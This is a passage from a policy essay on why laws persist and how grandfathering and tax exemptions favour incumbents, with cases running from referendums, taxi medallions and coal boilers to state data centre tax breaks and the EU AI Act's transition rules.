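Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, studied how durable laws are in general, which the taxi and milk examples cannot show. The study used the history of more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900, where the vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the level needed to pass.

Popular policies last longer than unpopular ones, so comparing all laws that passed with all proposals that failed would reveal little about the effect of passing. Freitas-Groff instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A proposal that wins 50.5 per cent of the vote probably has much the same support as one that wins 49.5 per cent, yet only the first becomes law. If the two groups still differ decades later, passing is probably the reason.

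Passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in force, against just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades, as supporters of failed proposals tried again, and then largely stopped narrowing. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that land conservation campaigners also kept trying early on. Where a local referendum barely failed, the municipality went on to hold about half a referendum more on average.

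Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence of laws mainly to inattention. A referendum takes place when interest in its subject is unusually high. Interest then fades, and the result lasts, whether the law passed or failed, because few people think about it. The study found no sign that voters changed their minds or that policies built up their own support. That counts against the theory in Coate and Morris's *Policy Persistence*, in which beneficiaries act in ways that make them willing to pay more to keep a policy. It also suggests that Tullock's trap is not the usual reason laws last. But most of the laws studied probably created nothing that anyone could sell, so the trap could still be powerful where there is a licence or a tax saving to protect. If inattention is the main cause, that is one argument for sunset clauses in AI rules, because a law with such a clause expires unless legislators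 vote to renew it.

Policies persisted less when they directly affected many people or had received heavy news coverage before the election campaign. There were also signs of weaker persistence for taxes and for laws in the US Congress, where legislators can bargain over the details and a failed proposal often returns in a weaker form. Otherwise, persistence hardly varied by topic. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary from Stanford's social science institute (IRiSS), reports a similar result for congressional legislation and for referendums in other countries, though those samples are much smaller.

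The close votes leave out laws that won easily, such as Proposition 13, which passed with about 65 per cent. A proposal that popular might well have become law later if it had failed in 1978. In a simulation in a later version of the paper, the effect of passing is about a quarter smaller after 100 years for proposals with more than 55 per cent support. The sample also contains too few laws of any one kind to show much about, for example, pollution rules. Finally, a policy can remain law after technology has made it irrelevant, which could well happen to any rule about AI.

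### Proposition 15

In November 2020, Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have ended the tax cap for large commercial and industrial properties and taxed them at market value. It would have exempted homes, farmland and most owners whose commercial property in the state was worth $3 million or less, and phased in the change over several years. The state's Legislative Analyst expected it to bring local governments and schools between $6.5 billion and $11.5 billion a year. Voters rejected the measure by 52 per cent to 48.

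Voters kept the cap for commercial property. Homeowners could easily have outvoted commercial landlords, and removing the cap would not have directly raised their own taxes. But opponents of the change argued that homes would be next and that landlords would pass the tax on to small shops through their leases. Homeowners who feared losing their own low assessments therefore had a reason to protect those of office towers. The vote does not prove that the cap is permanent, because the pandemic had closed many businesses that year, which made it a poor time to propose a business tax.

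Proposition 15 failed by a margin just inside Freitas-Groff's range for a close vote. Many measures that failed as narrowly have passed later. A single vote is also less likely to settle an issue when it concerns a famous law that affects many people, as this one did.

Proposition 19, on the same ballot, did limit the inheritance of low assessments. Voters approved it by about 51 per cent to 49. It had organised support from estate agents, who earn money when people move and who paid for much of the campaign. It also gave older homeowners who move a new benefit, although that benefit extended their tax advantage.

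### Taxi medallions after ride-hailing

New York created its taxi licences, called medallions, in 1937 and charged $10 for each. Their price peaked in 2014 at more than $1 million. Kay argued in 2004 that the city could no longer deregulate, because doing so would wipe out the savings of drivers who owned their cabs. He called the harm done by restrictive licensing irreversible.

Then a new technology made the medallion much less valuable without any repeal. A medallion gives a cab the right to pick up passengers who hail it in the street. Other cars could already carry passengers who had booked ahead, and the city did not limit their number. Uber arrived in 2011 with an app that made booking a car almost as quick as hailing a cab. By 2018 many medallions were selling for less than $200,000. Munger mentions this as a possible exception to the trap, in which digital platforms bypass a privilege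 that politicians cannot remove. It worked in New York only because the city's limit did not cover booked cars.

As Tullock had expected, the losses fell on recent buyers, many of them immigrant drivers, who owed far more than their medallions were worth. Early holders who had sold kept their gains. Reckless lending had pushed prices beyond what a cab could earn, so the end of scarcity explains only part of the fall. In 2021, after protests that included a hunger strike, the city agreed to a rescue that cut many drivers' loans to $200,000. It granted $30,000 towards that and guaranteed the rest, so the public did pay some compensation, but only after much of the damage was done.

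New York also created a new group of incumbents in 2018 when it stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars, which protected the drivers who already had one.

Ireland had already shown that a government could end a taxi limit outright. To ease a shortage in Dublin, the government planned to give new licences to existing operators, who could sell them to newcomers, which Kay called ingenious. The High Court struck the plan down in October 2000, forcing a decision that politicians had avoided for years. A month later the government removed the limit, and the number of taxis roughly tripled within about two years. Licence holders lost most of their investment, and the state later made only modest payments to those in hardship.

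### State taxes on internet access

In 1998 the US Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states and local governments from taxing internet access. A grandfather clause let those that already had such a tax keep it. The privileged incumbents here were governments, and internet subscribers in those states paid the tax.

Congress passed the ban on taxing internet access as a temporary measure and then extended it repeatedly, usually keeping the clause that let states with existing taxes continue to collect them. In 2016 it made the ban permanent but set the clause to expire on 30 June 2020. About half a dozen states, including Texas and Ohio, still relied on the clause, and they lost the right to collect the tax when it expired.

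This privilege expired on a preset date, although earlier expiry dates had been postponed for almost two decades. Three things made the last date easier to keep. The ban no longer needed renewal, so the states had no regular bill to which they could attach another extension. They also had four years to adjust their budgets. And because a state cannot sell its power to tax, nobody was in the position of the buyer in Tullock's argument, who had paid full price for the exemption and faced ruin without it.

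### Free carbon permits

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. Power stations and factories had to hand in one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and governments at first gave away almost all the permits, largely based on past emissions. Power companies still raised their prices, because each permit they used was one they could have sold. They kept the extra money customers paid, since the permits had cost them nothing.

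Governments also reserved free permits for new plants, so existing plants had less of an advantage over newcomers than the size of their own free allocations suggests. Newcomers could face a shortage if the reserve ran out, but they did not automatically have to buy what older rivals had received free.

In 2009 the EU changed the law so that most power companies would have to buy their permits at auction from 2013, with temporary exceptions for several poorer member states. Manufacturers kept many of their free permits by arguing that they would otherwise lose business to countries without a carbon price. Power companies could not make that argument as easily, since most electricity cannot come from far away. A 2023 law phases out free permits for products such as steel and cement between 2026 and 2034 and replaces them with a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods.

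Ending the power companies' free permits took a political decision, but the design of the market made that decision easier. Governments had given out the permits for only a few years at a time, so no company had a permanent right to them, and anyone buying a power station could see that the rules would soon come up for revision. Auctioning permits also brought national treasuries billions of euros a year, which gave them a reason to support reform, whereas the passengers in the taxi example had no ally that powerful.

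## Tax breaks and power contracts for early AI builders

American governments already give large tax breaks to companies that build data centres, the warehouses of computers on which developers train and run AI models. If a later builder can get the same break on the same terms, the break gives early builders no legal advantage. A break resembles California's property tax, which depends on when the owner bought the property, only if it depends on when a company started or on a contract it signed.

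One large federal income tax break does not favour early builders. Companies normally deduct the cost of a computer from their taxable profit over several years. A law of July 2025 lets them deduct the whole cost in the year they start using it, with no end date for the rule. On $1 billion of servers, at the federal rate of 21 per cent, the deductions save $210 million in tax either way. Taking them at once instead of in five equal yearly parts is worth about $22 million at 6 per cent interest, or 2 per cent of the purchase price. The rule excludes equipment that companies had contracted to buy before 20 January 2025, which puts some early buyers at a disadvantage.

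A new developer may still gain less from the write-off than Google or Microsoft, because a company with no profits yet must save the deduction for later years. An old company that loses money has the same problem, so this advantage comes from being profitable.

### What the states exempt

About forty states subsidise data centres, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). The most common subsidy is an exemption from sales tax, which otherwise adds several per cent to the price of equipment.

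Virginia has exempted data centre equipment from sales and use tax since 2010. The exemption covers servers, network equipment, cooling and generators, and companies that rent space in a data centre can also buy their own equipment tax-free, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* by JLARC, the legislature's auditor. An operator must sign an agreement with the state promising a minimum investment, normally $150 million, and a minimum number of jobs. The exemption also covers replacement equipment, which data centres need about every five years. In the year to June 2025, 56 operators saved $1.94 billion on $33.2 billion of equipment, up from $928 million in savings two years earlier, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026).

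For most companies the exemption ends on 30 June 2035, regardless of when they signed. A company that signs in 2034 therefore gets about one year of it, as VEDP's *Virginia Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Information Packet* shows. Companies that sign earlier get more years, but the exemption gives them no advantage over newer competitors at any given moment. An old company and a new one would both be exempt on servers bought in 2034 and both pay the tax on servers bought in 2036.

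The largest projects can keep the exemption until 2040 or 2050 by promising more investment and jobs, as Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) explains. Amazon's cloud business promised to invest at least $35 billion under a deal with the state, according to Government Technology's *Virginia Court Case Could Influence Other Data Center Fights*. After 2035, a company with an extension could buy servers tax-free while a smaller rival in the same state paid the tax.

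Texas gives each project its own exemption term of ten to twenty years, depending on its size, so a late builder gets as many years as an early one. Cobler and Mahajan (2026) reported in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* that the exemption costs the state more than $1 billion a year. Texas has done little to check whether companies meet the exemption's conditions. It had audited 20 of the 138 qualifying data centres by July 2026 and found six out of compliance, according to Cobler (2026) in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*.

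Iowa has the clearest tax advantage for sites that were operating before a set date. A company that invests at least $200 million within six years is permanently exempt from sales tax on computers, regardless of when it arrives. The exemption for electricity and backup fuel is permanent only at sites that were operating before 6 June 2025, according to the Iowa Department of Revenue. Newer sites get that exemption for ten years in cities of more than 30,000 people and fifteen years elsewhere.

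That privilege is small. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock and pays $60 per megawatt-hour spends about $53 million a year on electricity, so a 6 per cent tax would add $3.2 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of the $3.8 billion that the data centre itself costs at Epoch AI's typical price, and a newcomer will not pay the tax until its eleventh or sixteenth year.

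Many local governments also offer a property tax abatement, an agreement to waive some or all of the tax on a property for a set time. Iowa exempts a data centre's equipment from property tax but not its land or buildings, according to the Iowa Department of Revenue's *Iowa Data Center Business Property Tax Exemption* (2025). An abatement that a county negotiates with one company can favour that company over later builders, who have to negotiate their own. Virginia's counties tax data centre equipment every year and collect substantial revenue from it.

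### Ending the tax break for newcomers only

The cost of these exemptions, and public anger about electricity and water use, led legislators in at least 25 states to introduce bills against them in 2026. Eight states passed one. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counts Maine as the only state to repeal all its data centre tax breaks, but even Maine's law applies only to data centres that begin operating on or after 1 August 2026, as Leddy (2026), in *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives*, reported. Elsewhere, too, existing sites mostly kept what they had:

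| State | Change in 2026 | Effect on existing holders |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | No new applications from July 2026 to June 2029 | Keep the exemption for up to ten years |
| Illinois | Governor paused new agreements from July | Keep their agreements |
| Maine | Data centres that open from August lose the tax breaks | Keep the tax breaks |
| Ohio | Governor paused new applications after May | Keep the exemption |
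| Washington | Exemption ended for replacement servers and refurbished sites | Pay tax on their next servers |

These changes give existing beneficiaries an advantage over newcomers that the original exemptions did not. Before July 2026, anyone who invested enough in Arizona could get the exemption. Suppose two companies each buy $1 billion of servers for sites in Phoenix in 2028. The one that the state certified in 2025 pays no sales tax, while the newcomer owes $56 million at the state rate of 5.6 per cent. The legislature wanted to limit a subsidy, but it kept the benefit for companies that already had it. Arizona Globe's *Kavanagh Defends Data Center Tax-Break Freeze in Budget Deal* (2026) describes the protection of existing agreements as part of a political middle ground.

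Virginia's Senate tried to end the exemption for everyone on 1 January 2027, more than eight years early (DLA Piper, 2026). The House of Delegates wanted to keep it but add clean energy conditions. The dispute kept the legislature from passing a budget in its regular session. Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed early repeal, warning of "totally foreseeable legal action" from companies with agreements, according to NOTUS's *‘The Battle Line Has Been Drawn’ Around Virginia’s Data Centers*. The exemption was still in force in November 2026.

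The industry argues that investors need rules they can rely on for years. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told E&E News that changing them midstream creates "significant uncertainty". This is a good reason to honour signed agreements, because a company that paid extra for an exempt site would lose out if the state broke its agreement, a problem known as Tullock's transitional gains trap. The argument is weaker for servers that nobody has ordered yet, unless the state promised to exempt them.

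Existing data centres in Washington State keep the tax they saved on past purchases but pay tax on replacement servers. The governor's office expects this to raise $60 million a year, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026). If owners replace their servers every five years, most of the older centres' advantage should be gone in five years. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centres. Doing that while older ones could still replace their servers tax-free would have created the same gap as in Arizona.

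New York went further in July 2026 and stopped construction for a year on data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. A construction ban may help existing owners more than any tax exemption, because newcomers cannot pay to get around it.

### What an exemption is worth against a rival

Suppose an incumbent fills a data centre with $10 billion of servers and replaces them every five years. Over 20 years it buys four sets for $40 billion, and an exemption from a 6 per cent sales tax saves it $2.4 billion. Discounted at 6 per cent a year, those savings are worth about $1.6 billion at the start. If the exemption covered only the first set, as it might under a law like Washington's, the incumbent would save $600 million.

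If the incumbent also spends $5 billion on the building and $4 billion on electricity over the 20 years, the whole project costs $49 billion, and an entrant without the exemption pays about 5 per cent more. The figure for Virginia is similar, where the tax saved in 2025 equalled 4 per cent of all the money that operators invested. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, said that repeal could raise costs by upwards of 7 per cent.

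A 5 per cent cost gap would rarely keep out an otherwise competitive firm. In Schmalensee's model of running costs, cutting the incumbent's unit cost by 5 per cent, from 0.4 to 0.38, lowers the highest cost at which an entrant can compete only from 0.7 to 0.69. The exemption therefore excludes only entrants whose costs are about 80 per cent higher than the incumbent's. But even a 5 per cent gap would matter if the firms sold identical products and competed on price instead of quantity, because the lower-cost firm could charge slightly less than its rival's cost and take every customer.

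An entrant can also avoid the tax by building in one of the many other states that still offer an exemption, such as Kentucky, which expanded its own in 2025. Or it can rent, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. In Virginia, a new tenant in an old data centre can buy servers tax-free under the landlord's agreement. The landlord may keep the saving, as may have happened with commercial property under Proposition 13, but that would not favour old tenants over new ones.

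The exemptions are therefore more likely to affect who owns data centres than who develops AI models. Ownership is already concentrated. Five companies received 82 per cent of Virginia's tax benefit in 2023, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group citing JLARC. A cloud company that also develops its own models saves the tax on its own computers and can collect rent from its rivals.

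### Amazon's sales tax advantage

Online retail is the closest precedent for a technology company with a large sales tax advantage. In *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make a retailer collect sales tax unless the retailer had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Customers were supposed to pay the tax themselves, but few did. Amazon opened in 1995 and for years kept its warehouses out of many large states. With a 7 per cent tax, a $1,000 television cost $1,070 in a local shop and $1,000 from Amazon.

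From about 2011, more states passed laws or made deals under which Amazon collected sales tax. Baugh, Ben-David and Park (2014), in *Can Taxes Shape an Industry?*, used transaction records to see how households responded. Purchases from Amazon fell by 9.4 per cent, or by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price. Large purchases fell by 29.1 per cent, or by 3.9 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price. They also found some evidence that customers had switched from Amazon to competing electronics retailers.

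The tax advantage clearly won Amazon sales, especially of expensive goods that customers could easily find elsewhere. If AI customers responded as Amazon's did, a developer that had to raise its prices by 5 per cent to cover a tax its rivals avoided would lose between 6 and 20 per cent of its sales. The lower figure is probably closer for AI, since models differ more than televisions do and switching can take work. Either loss would hurt a new company, though it could survive if its product were good.

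Amazon kept its lead after losing the advantage. Its yearly sales grew from $61 billion in 2012 to $178 billion in 2017, by which time it was collecting tax on its own goods in every state that had a sales tax. Untaxed sales in earlier years had helped pay for warehouses and attract customers, so a temporary legal advantage may have given Amazon a lasting lead in the market. Baugh and colleagues' results cannot show how much of the lead came from those years.

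In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court voted five to four to overturn the rule that a state could require a seller to collect sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there. South Dakota's law required out-of-state sellers to collect tax if they made more than $100,000 in sales or at least 200 separate sales in the state each year. The law did not apply to past sales, but having started early did not exempt an online seller from collecting tax on later ones.

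Amazon's advantage had never depended on its age either. Any new online shop could sell without collecting sales tax in states where it had no premises, so the losers were mainly local shops. The ruling may have been harder on small online sellers than on Amazon. In his dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that more than 10,000 jurisdictions charge sales tax, each with its own rates and definitions. Amazon had already built systems to handle them, while small sellers now had to pay for similar ones.

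### Do the exemptions pay for themselves?

Supporters say that exempting servers is ordinary tax policy. If a state taxes the machines a business buys and then what it sells, customers pay tax on tax. Most states exempt factory machinery for this reason, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states should exempt servers too. Walczak's *State Taxation of Data Centers* (2025) also defends the principle.

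The principle is sound, but it does not justify a minimum investment of $200 million. In Iowa, a company that invests $20 million gets back only half the tax on its servers, for ten years, while the largest companies are permanently exempt from that tax. The principle also does not justify exempting a company that applied in June and taxing one that applied in July. A state that followed it would exempt everyone's servers, which would remove the advantages of being large or applying early.

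Supporters also point to jobs and investment. Virginia's exemption produced more jobs per $1 million than any of the state's other incentives except grants, according to Cardinal News (2026). But operators reported only 1,610 new jobs in the year to June 2025, one for every $1.2 million of tax saved, although many of those jobs will last for years and the spending supports others. *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026) found that companies in Washington state's three most urban counties saved $42.4 million and reported 53 permanent jobs that could support a family and nearly 300 temporary construction jobs.

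Virginia's agencies have published very different estimates of how the tax revenue from the exemption compares with the tax waived. In its report, the Department of Taxation expects the investments of 2024 and 2025 to bring in $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in waived sales tax. JLARC found that the activity the exemption attracted between 2021 and 2025 returned 22 cents in state tax for each dollar waived, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). JLARC had earlier estimated 48 cents.

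Much of the difference is local property tax. JLARC's figure excludes this tax, which probably makes up much of the $3.6 billion in local revenue forecast in the Department's report. Counties with many data centres benefit greatly from the exemption, while the state budget pays for most of it.

The answer also depends on how many data centres would have come anyway. Let R be the other taxes that the investments generate, C the sales tax waived, and b the share of investment that came because of the exemption. With the exemption, the governments collect R. Without it they would collect (1 − b) × (R + C), because fewer data centres would come but those would pay sales tax. The two are equal when

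b = C / (R + C)

With the Department's figures, b is 38 per cent. If the exemption attracted more than that share of the investment, state and local governments together gained revenue overall, before counting what they spend on services for the data centres. Counting only the state's own $1.7 billion of revenue raises b to about 65 per cent.

JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, far above either figure. That estimate may be too high now. Companies have an incentive to tell an auditor that a tax break matters to them, and the shortage of sites with enough power has made it harder to leave a good one. Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) mentions signs that companies would build substantially even without tax breaks. If the true share were half of JLARC's estimate, Virginia's governments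 would still gain overall, although the state budget would not.

This calculation applies to each state separately. A data centre that leaves Virginia for Ohio is a loss to Virginia but not to the country. If all forty states ended their exemptions together, companies would still build most of the data centres somewhere in the United States, and the states would collect billions more in tax. No state can get that result alone, so each has a reason to keep offering the tax break.

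### Electricity for old and new customers

New data centres also face stricter terms for connecting to the electricity grid. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff, or schedule of charges, for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus. A new data centre that needs more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to twelve years. It must also prove that it can afford the commitment, and it must pay a fee if it cancels. Data centres with earlier contracts kept their old terms.

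A company that reserves 100 megawatts must pay for at least 85, so the minimum adds nothing to its bill if it uses 95 but does if it uses only 50. The rule is therefore hardest on companies that cannot predict their demand or have little money to offer as security, which is more likely to be true of a new AI developer than of Amazon.

The stricter terms have a reasonable purpose, which is to protect a utility's other customers. If a utility builds a $1 billion line for a data centre that closes after five years, those customers may have to pay the remaining cost. JLARC recommended that Virginia's largest utility plan for this risk. The same risk exists with an old data centre if the lines built for it are not yet paid off, but it shrinks as customers pay for them.

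Households can pay more even if no data centre closes. When demand grows faster than supply, utilities turn to more expensive power stations, and the higher wholesale price reaches everyone on the grid. JLARC found that Virginia's data centres were paying the full cost of their service but that their growth would probably raise other customers' bills. A second National Taxpayers Union paper disputes how much data centres have raised prices so far, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that found fuel was the largest cause of higher prices nationally between 2024 and 2025. That finding does not contradict JLARC's warning, which was about future growth.

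Early data centres also pay the higher wholesale price, unless they fixed their price in advance. Their existing grid connection is a more valuable advantage. AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres around Columbus in March 2023 and resumed only after the regulator's decision more than two years later. At the recent pace of growth in training runs, a developer that waits two years for power will need twenty-five times as much computing to match the leaders. A 5 per cent tax saving is minor by comparison, although a developer that can rent capacity elsewhere does not have to wait.

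## Grandfathering: exempting what already exists

Arizona kept its data centre tax break for companies that already had it and closed it to newcomers. Legislatures do this far more often with rules than with subsidies. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) describes many American laws on pollution, cars, workplaces and buildings that set stricter standards for plants and products that entered service later. Grandfathering, the most common version, either exempts what already exists or holds it to a looser rule.

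*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "grandfathering" to Southern states that once set high barriers to voting but excused anyone whose grandfather had been eligible to vote, which in practice meant white citizens.

Economists worry about a side effect they call new source bias. If only new equipment must meet the stricter rule, owners have a reason to keep old equipment running.

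### An old plant and a new one

Suppose an old plant makes its product for $40 a unit with no pollution controls, and adding controls would raise that to $50. A new plant with controls would cost $43 a unit, including construction. If the law exempts the old plant, the old plant undercuts the new one by $3 a unit and stays open. If the law requires controls at both, the old plant costs $7 a unit more than the new one and closes.

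An exemption can even leave the air dirtier than no law at all. Suppose the new plant would cost $38 a unit without controls, and that its modern design makes it cleaner than the old one anyway:

| Rule | Plant that runs | Cost per unit | Pollution per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | New, without controls | $38 | 6 kg |
| Controls on new plants only | Old, without controls | $40 | 10 kg |
| Controls on both | New, with controls | $43 | 1 kg |

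The rule for new plants keeps the new plant from replacing the old one, so pollution is 10 kg instead of the 6 kg it would have been with no rule. This can happen wherever new equipment is cleaner even without regulation, which Stavins considers the usual case. Extending the rule to the old plant costs $3 a unit and removes 9 kg of pollution, so it is worth doing if a kilogram causes more than about 33 cents of harm.

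How much longer old plants last depends on how much the rule adds to the price of a new one. In Stavins's model, maintenance costs rise as a machine ages, and the owner scraps it when they equal the revenue it brings in. Competition keeps that revenue just high enough to pay for a new machine. If M is the price of a new plant, maintenance rises by c every year and interest is ignored for simplicity, owners scrap a plant at age

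T = √(2M / c)

The formula for how long a plant lasts has the same form as the one for how long a family stays in its home. If a plant costs $450 million and maintenance rises by $1 million a year, it lasts 30 years and must earn $30 million a year. If the law then requires $150 million of controls on new plants, nobody will build until yearly revenue reaches $34.6 million, so prices rise, and an exempt plant is worth running until it is almost 35. If the controls also cost $3 million a year to operate, the exempt plant lasts nearly 38 years. Customers pay the higher prices to the owners of old plants the whole time.

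### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

The best-known case is the American Clean Air Act. The 1970 law limited sulphur dioxide from large coal boilers whose construction began after 1971. Amendments in 1977 added New Source Review, a permit process that required large new boilers to remove up to 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise emit. In practice, this meant installing a scrubber, which cost $25 million to $150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler, according to government estimates that Bialek and colleagues cite. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions.

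Congress expected the exemption to fade as old plants closed. People then thought a coal plant had a useful life of about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the plants already over 20 years old would be gone within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 per cent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

That figure does not prove that the exemption kept them open. They may have stayed open because engineers learned to make boilers last longer, or because local opposition blocked new plants. Early studies that tried to isolate the effect of regulation had mixed results. One that Stavins reviews found that environmental rules raised the age of power plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983, but it mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. Another found that utilities ran their new, scrubbed boilers less and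 their old ones more, because scrubbers are expensive to operate. Arik Levinson found no significant effect on the age of factories in printing and paint manufacturing. The results may differ because scrubbers account for a far larger share of a power plant's costs than most pollution controls do of a paint factory's.

Cars are a milder example. Stricter emission standards in 1981 made new cars more expensive, so people kept old ones longer. Howard Gruenspecht estimated that carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 per cent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the new standards, but 4.5 per cent lower by 1990. The increase was temporary because old cars wear out fairly soon.

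The exemption also gave utilities a reason to put off upgrades to old plants that would have saved fuel or cut pollution, because a utility that improved a boiler risked having to fit a scrubber. In lawsuits that began in 1999, the government alleged that some utilities had carried out large rebuilding projects and described them as routine maintenance. In the case against Duke Energy, a company representative admitted that by the late 1980s some exempt plants were often or always out of service. Duke then spent several times the original cost of the generating units on replacing or redesigning their parts.

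### How long the effect lasted

The most thorough test came almost half a century after the law. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the exemption affected the survival, use and emissions of coal boilers.

Exempt boilers are by definition older than regulated ones, and age affects all three outcomes. In its 2022 working paper, the team explains how it tried to separate the effect of exemption from the effect of age. New Source Review covered large utility boilers first, medium-sized commercial and industrial boilers from 1984 and much smaller ones from 1989, so two boilers of similar age could have a different legal status. The team also controlled for each boiler's age, size, type of owner and location, the year, and the other sulphur rules it faced. To account for those rules, the team built a record of state sulphur limits going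 back to 1970, which earlier studies had lacked.

In the published results, an exempt boiler was 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a reduction of 60 per cent. That implies a yearly retirement rate of about 1.6 per cent with the exemption and 4 per cent without it. If those rates held for 30 years, 62 per cent of exempt boilers would survive, compared with 29 per cent of non-exempt boilers. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 13 per cent of the hours in a year.

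In the working paper, exempt boilers also emitted more sulphur dioxide in each hour they ran, about 2 extra pounds per megawatt of capacity, or roughly 1,000 pounds for a 500-megawatt boiler. The exemption had less effect in states with strict sulphur limits of their own, as one would expect if the cause was the cost gap between old and new boilers.

The estimates of harm are much less certain. The published paper puts the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year and calls the calculation conservative. The working paper had put it at $65 billion for 1998 alone, even though its estimated effects on retirement and running hours were smaller. The 26-fold difference between the two versions shows that the dollar figure depends heavily on its assumptions. A national cap on sulphur dioxide from the 1990s complicates any such estimate, because while the cap was binding,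 any permit used by an exempt boiler was unavailable to other plants. The effect on retirement is more certain and matters most for other industries. Boilers that Congress expected to disappear within a generation were still benefiting from the exemption decades later.

### Why exempt anything, and for how long?

There are good reasons to regulate old equipment more leniently. A retrofit usually costs more than building the same controls into a new plant, as in Shavell's example of the smoke scrubber. Owners also invested lawfully under the old rules. And an exemption may be necessary to pass any law at all, since it splits the industry by winning over firms that have finished growing and will accept a rule that falls on their future competitors.

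Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, both then at New York University, answered each point in their Regulatory Review essay, *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*. They argue that the extra cost of a retrofit justifies waiting, but that this justification weakens every year as the old plant's maintenance bills grow and pollution controls get cheaper. They also argue that investors know laws change, and that nobody compensates them when demand falls or a better technology appears. Protecting investors from new laws encourages them to overinvest in harmful activities that are not yet regulated. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) likewise concludes that fairness does not justify exemptions without significant limits.

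On whether exemptions are politically necessary, Revesz and Lienke point to the Clean Water Act of 1972, which Congress passed only two years after the Clean Air Act and which did regulate existing factories. Those factories had five years to meet a fairly lax standard and six more to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new factories. This is good evidence that a permanent exemption was not always necessary, though it does not show that the Clean Air Act would have passed on the same terms. Their stronger argument is that an exemption does not permanently win over the firms that receive it, because they go on lobbying to keep it. Stavins adds that established firms may want strict rules for newcomers, because such rules keep competitors out and prices up.

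Revesz and Lienke would have given old plants some relief, and one of their suggestions was to exempt each power plant until it was 30 years old, the end of its expected life. Even with that end date, the exemption would have been generous. At 6 per cent interest, the owner of a brand-new plant would have kept 83 per cent of the value of a permanent exemption.

If an exemption has no end date, how long it lasts depends on which changes to a plant end it. If small changes do, owners are discouraged from making useful upgrades, but a loose rule lets them rebuild the plant piece by piece and keep the exemption forever. From 2002, the George W. Bush administration let owners do more work on old plants without triggering New Source Review. Nash and Revesz accept that this encouraged some worthwhile modernisation, but they argue that it also discouraged modernisation that owners would otherwise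 have carried out.

### Letting newcomers share the exemption

In 1976 the US Congress required makers of the riskiest medical devices to prove them safe and effective before sale. Makers of the thousands of devices already in use could keep selling them at least until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for evidence. Congress saw that this could give those makers a monopoly, so it let a newcomer sell a device after showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the statute.

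In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 on a 510(k) application. The 510(k) route is like letting the new plant in the factory example run without controls too. The newcomer can compete, and its product may well be better than the old one, but neither product has to meet the new standard.

The shared exemption also outlasts the original products. A device cleared this way can serve as the comparison for the next one, and over decades the designs drift away from anything doctors used in 1976. The FDA cleared an all-metal hip from DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, by this route without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010 because too many were failing, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide.

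One faulty hip implant is not enough evidence to judge the whole 510(k) route. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues found in 2011 that 71 per cent of the most serious device recalls over five years involved 510(k) products, but most devices that the FDA reviews take that route, so the figure does not show that they are riskier than average. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, made a more basic criticism the same year, that a device's resemblance to an older one is little evidence of safety if nobody ever tested the older one. It recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it.

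### What the EU AI Act exempts

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains several exemptions for existing products, all in Article 111. In July 2026 the EU changed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The current terms, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are as follows:

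| Product | On the market before | Must comply |
|---|---|---|
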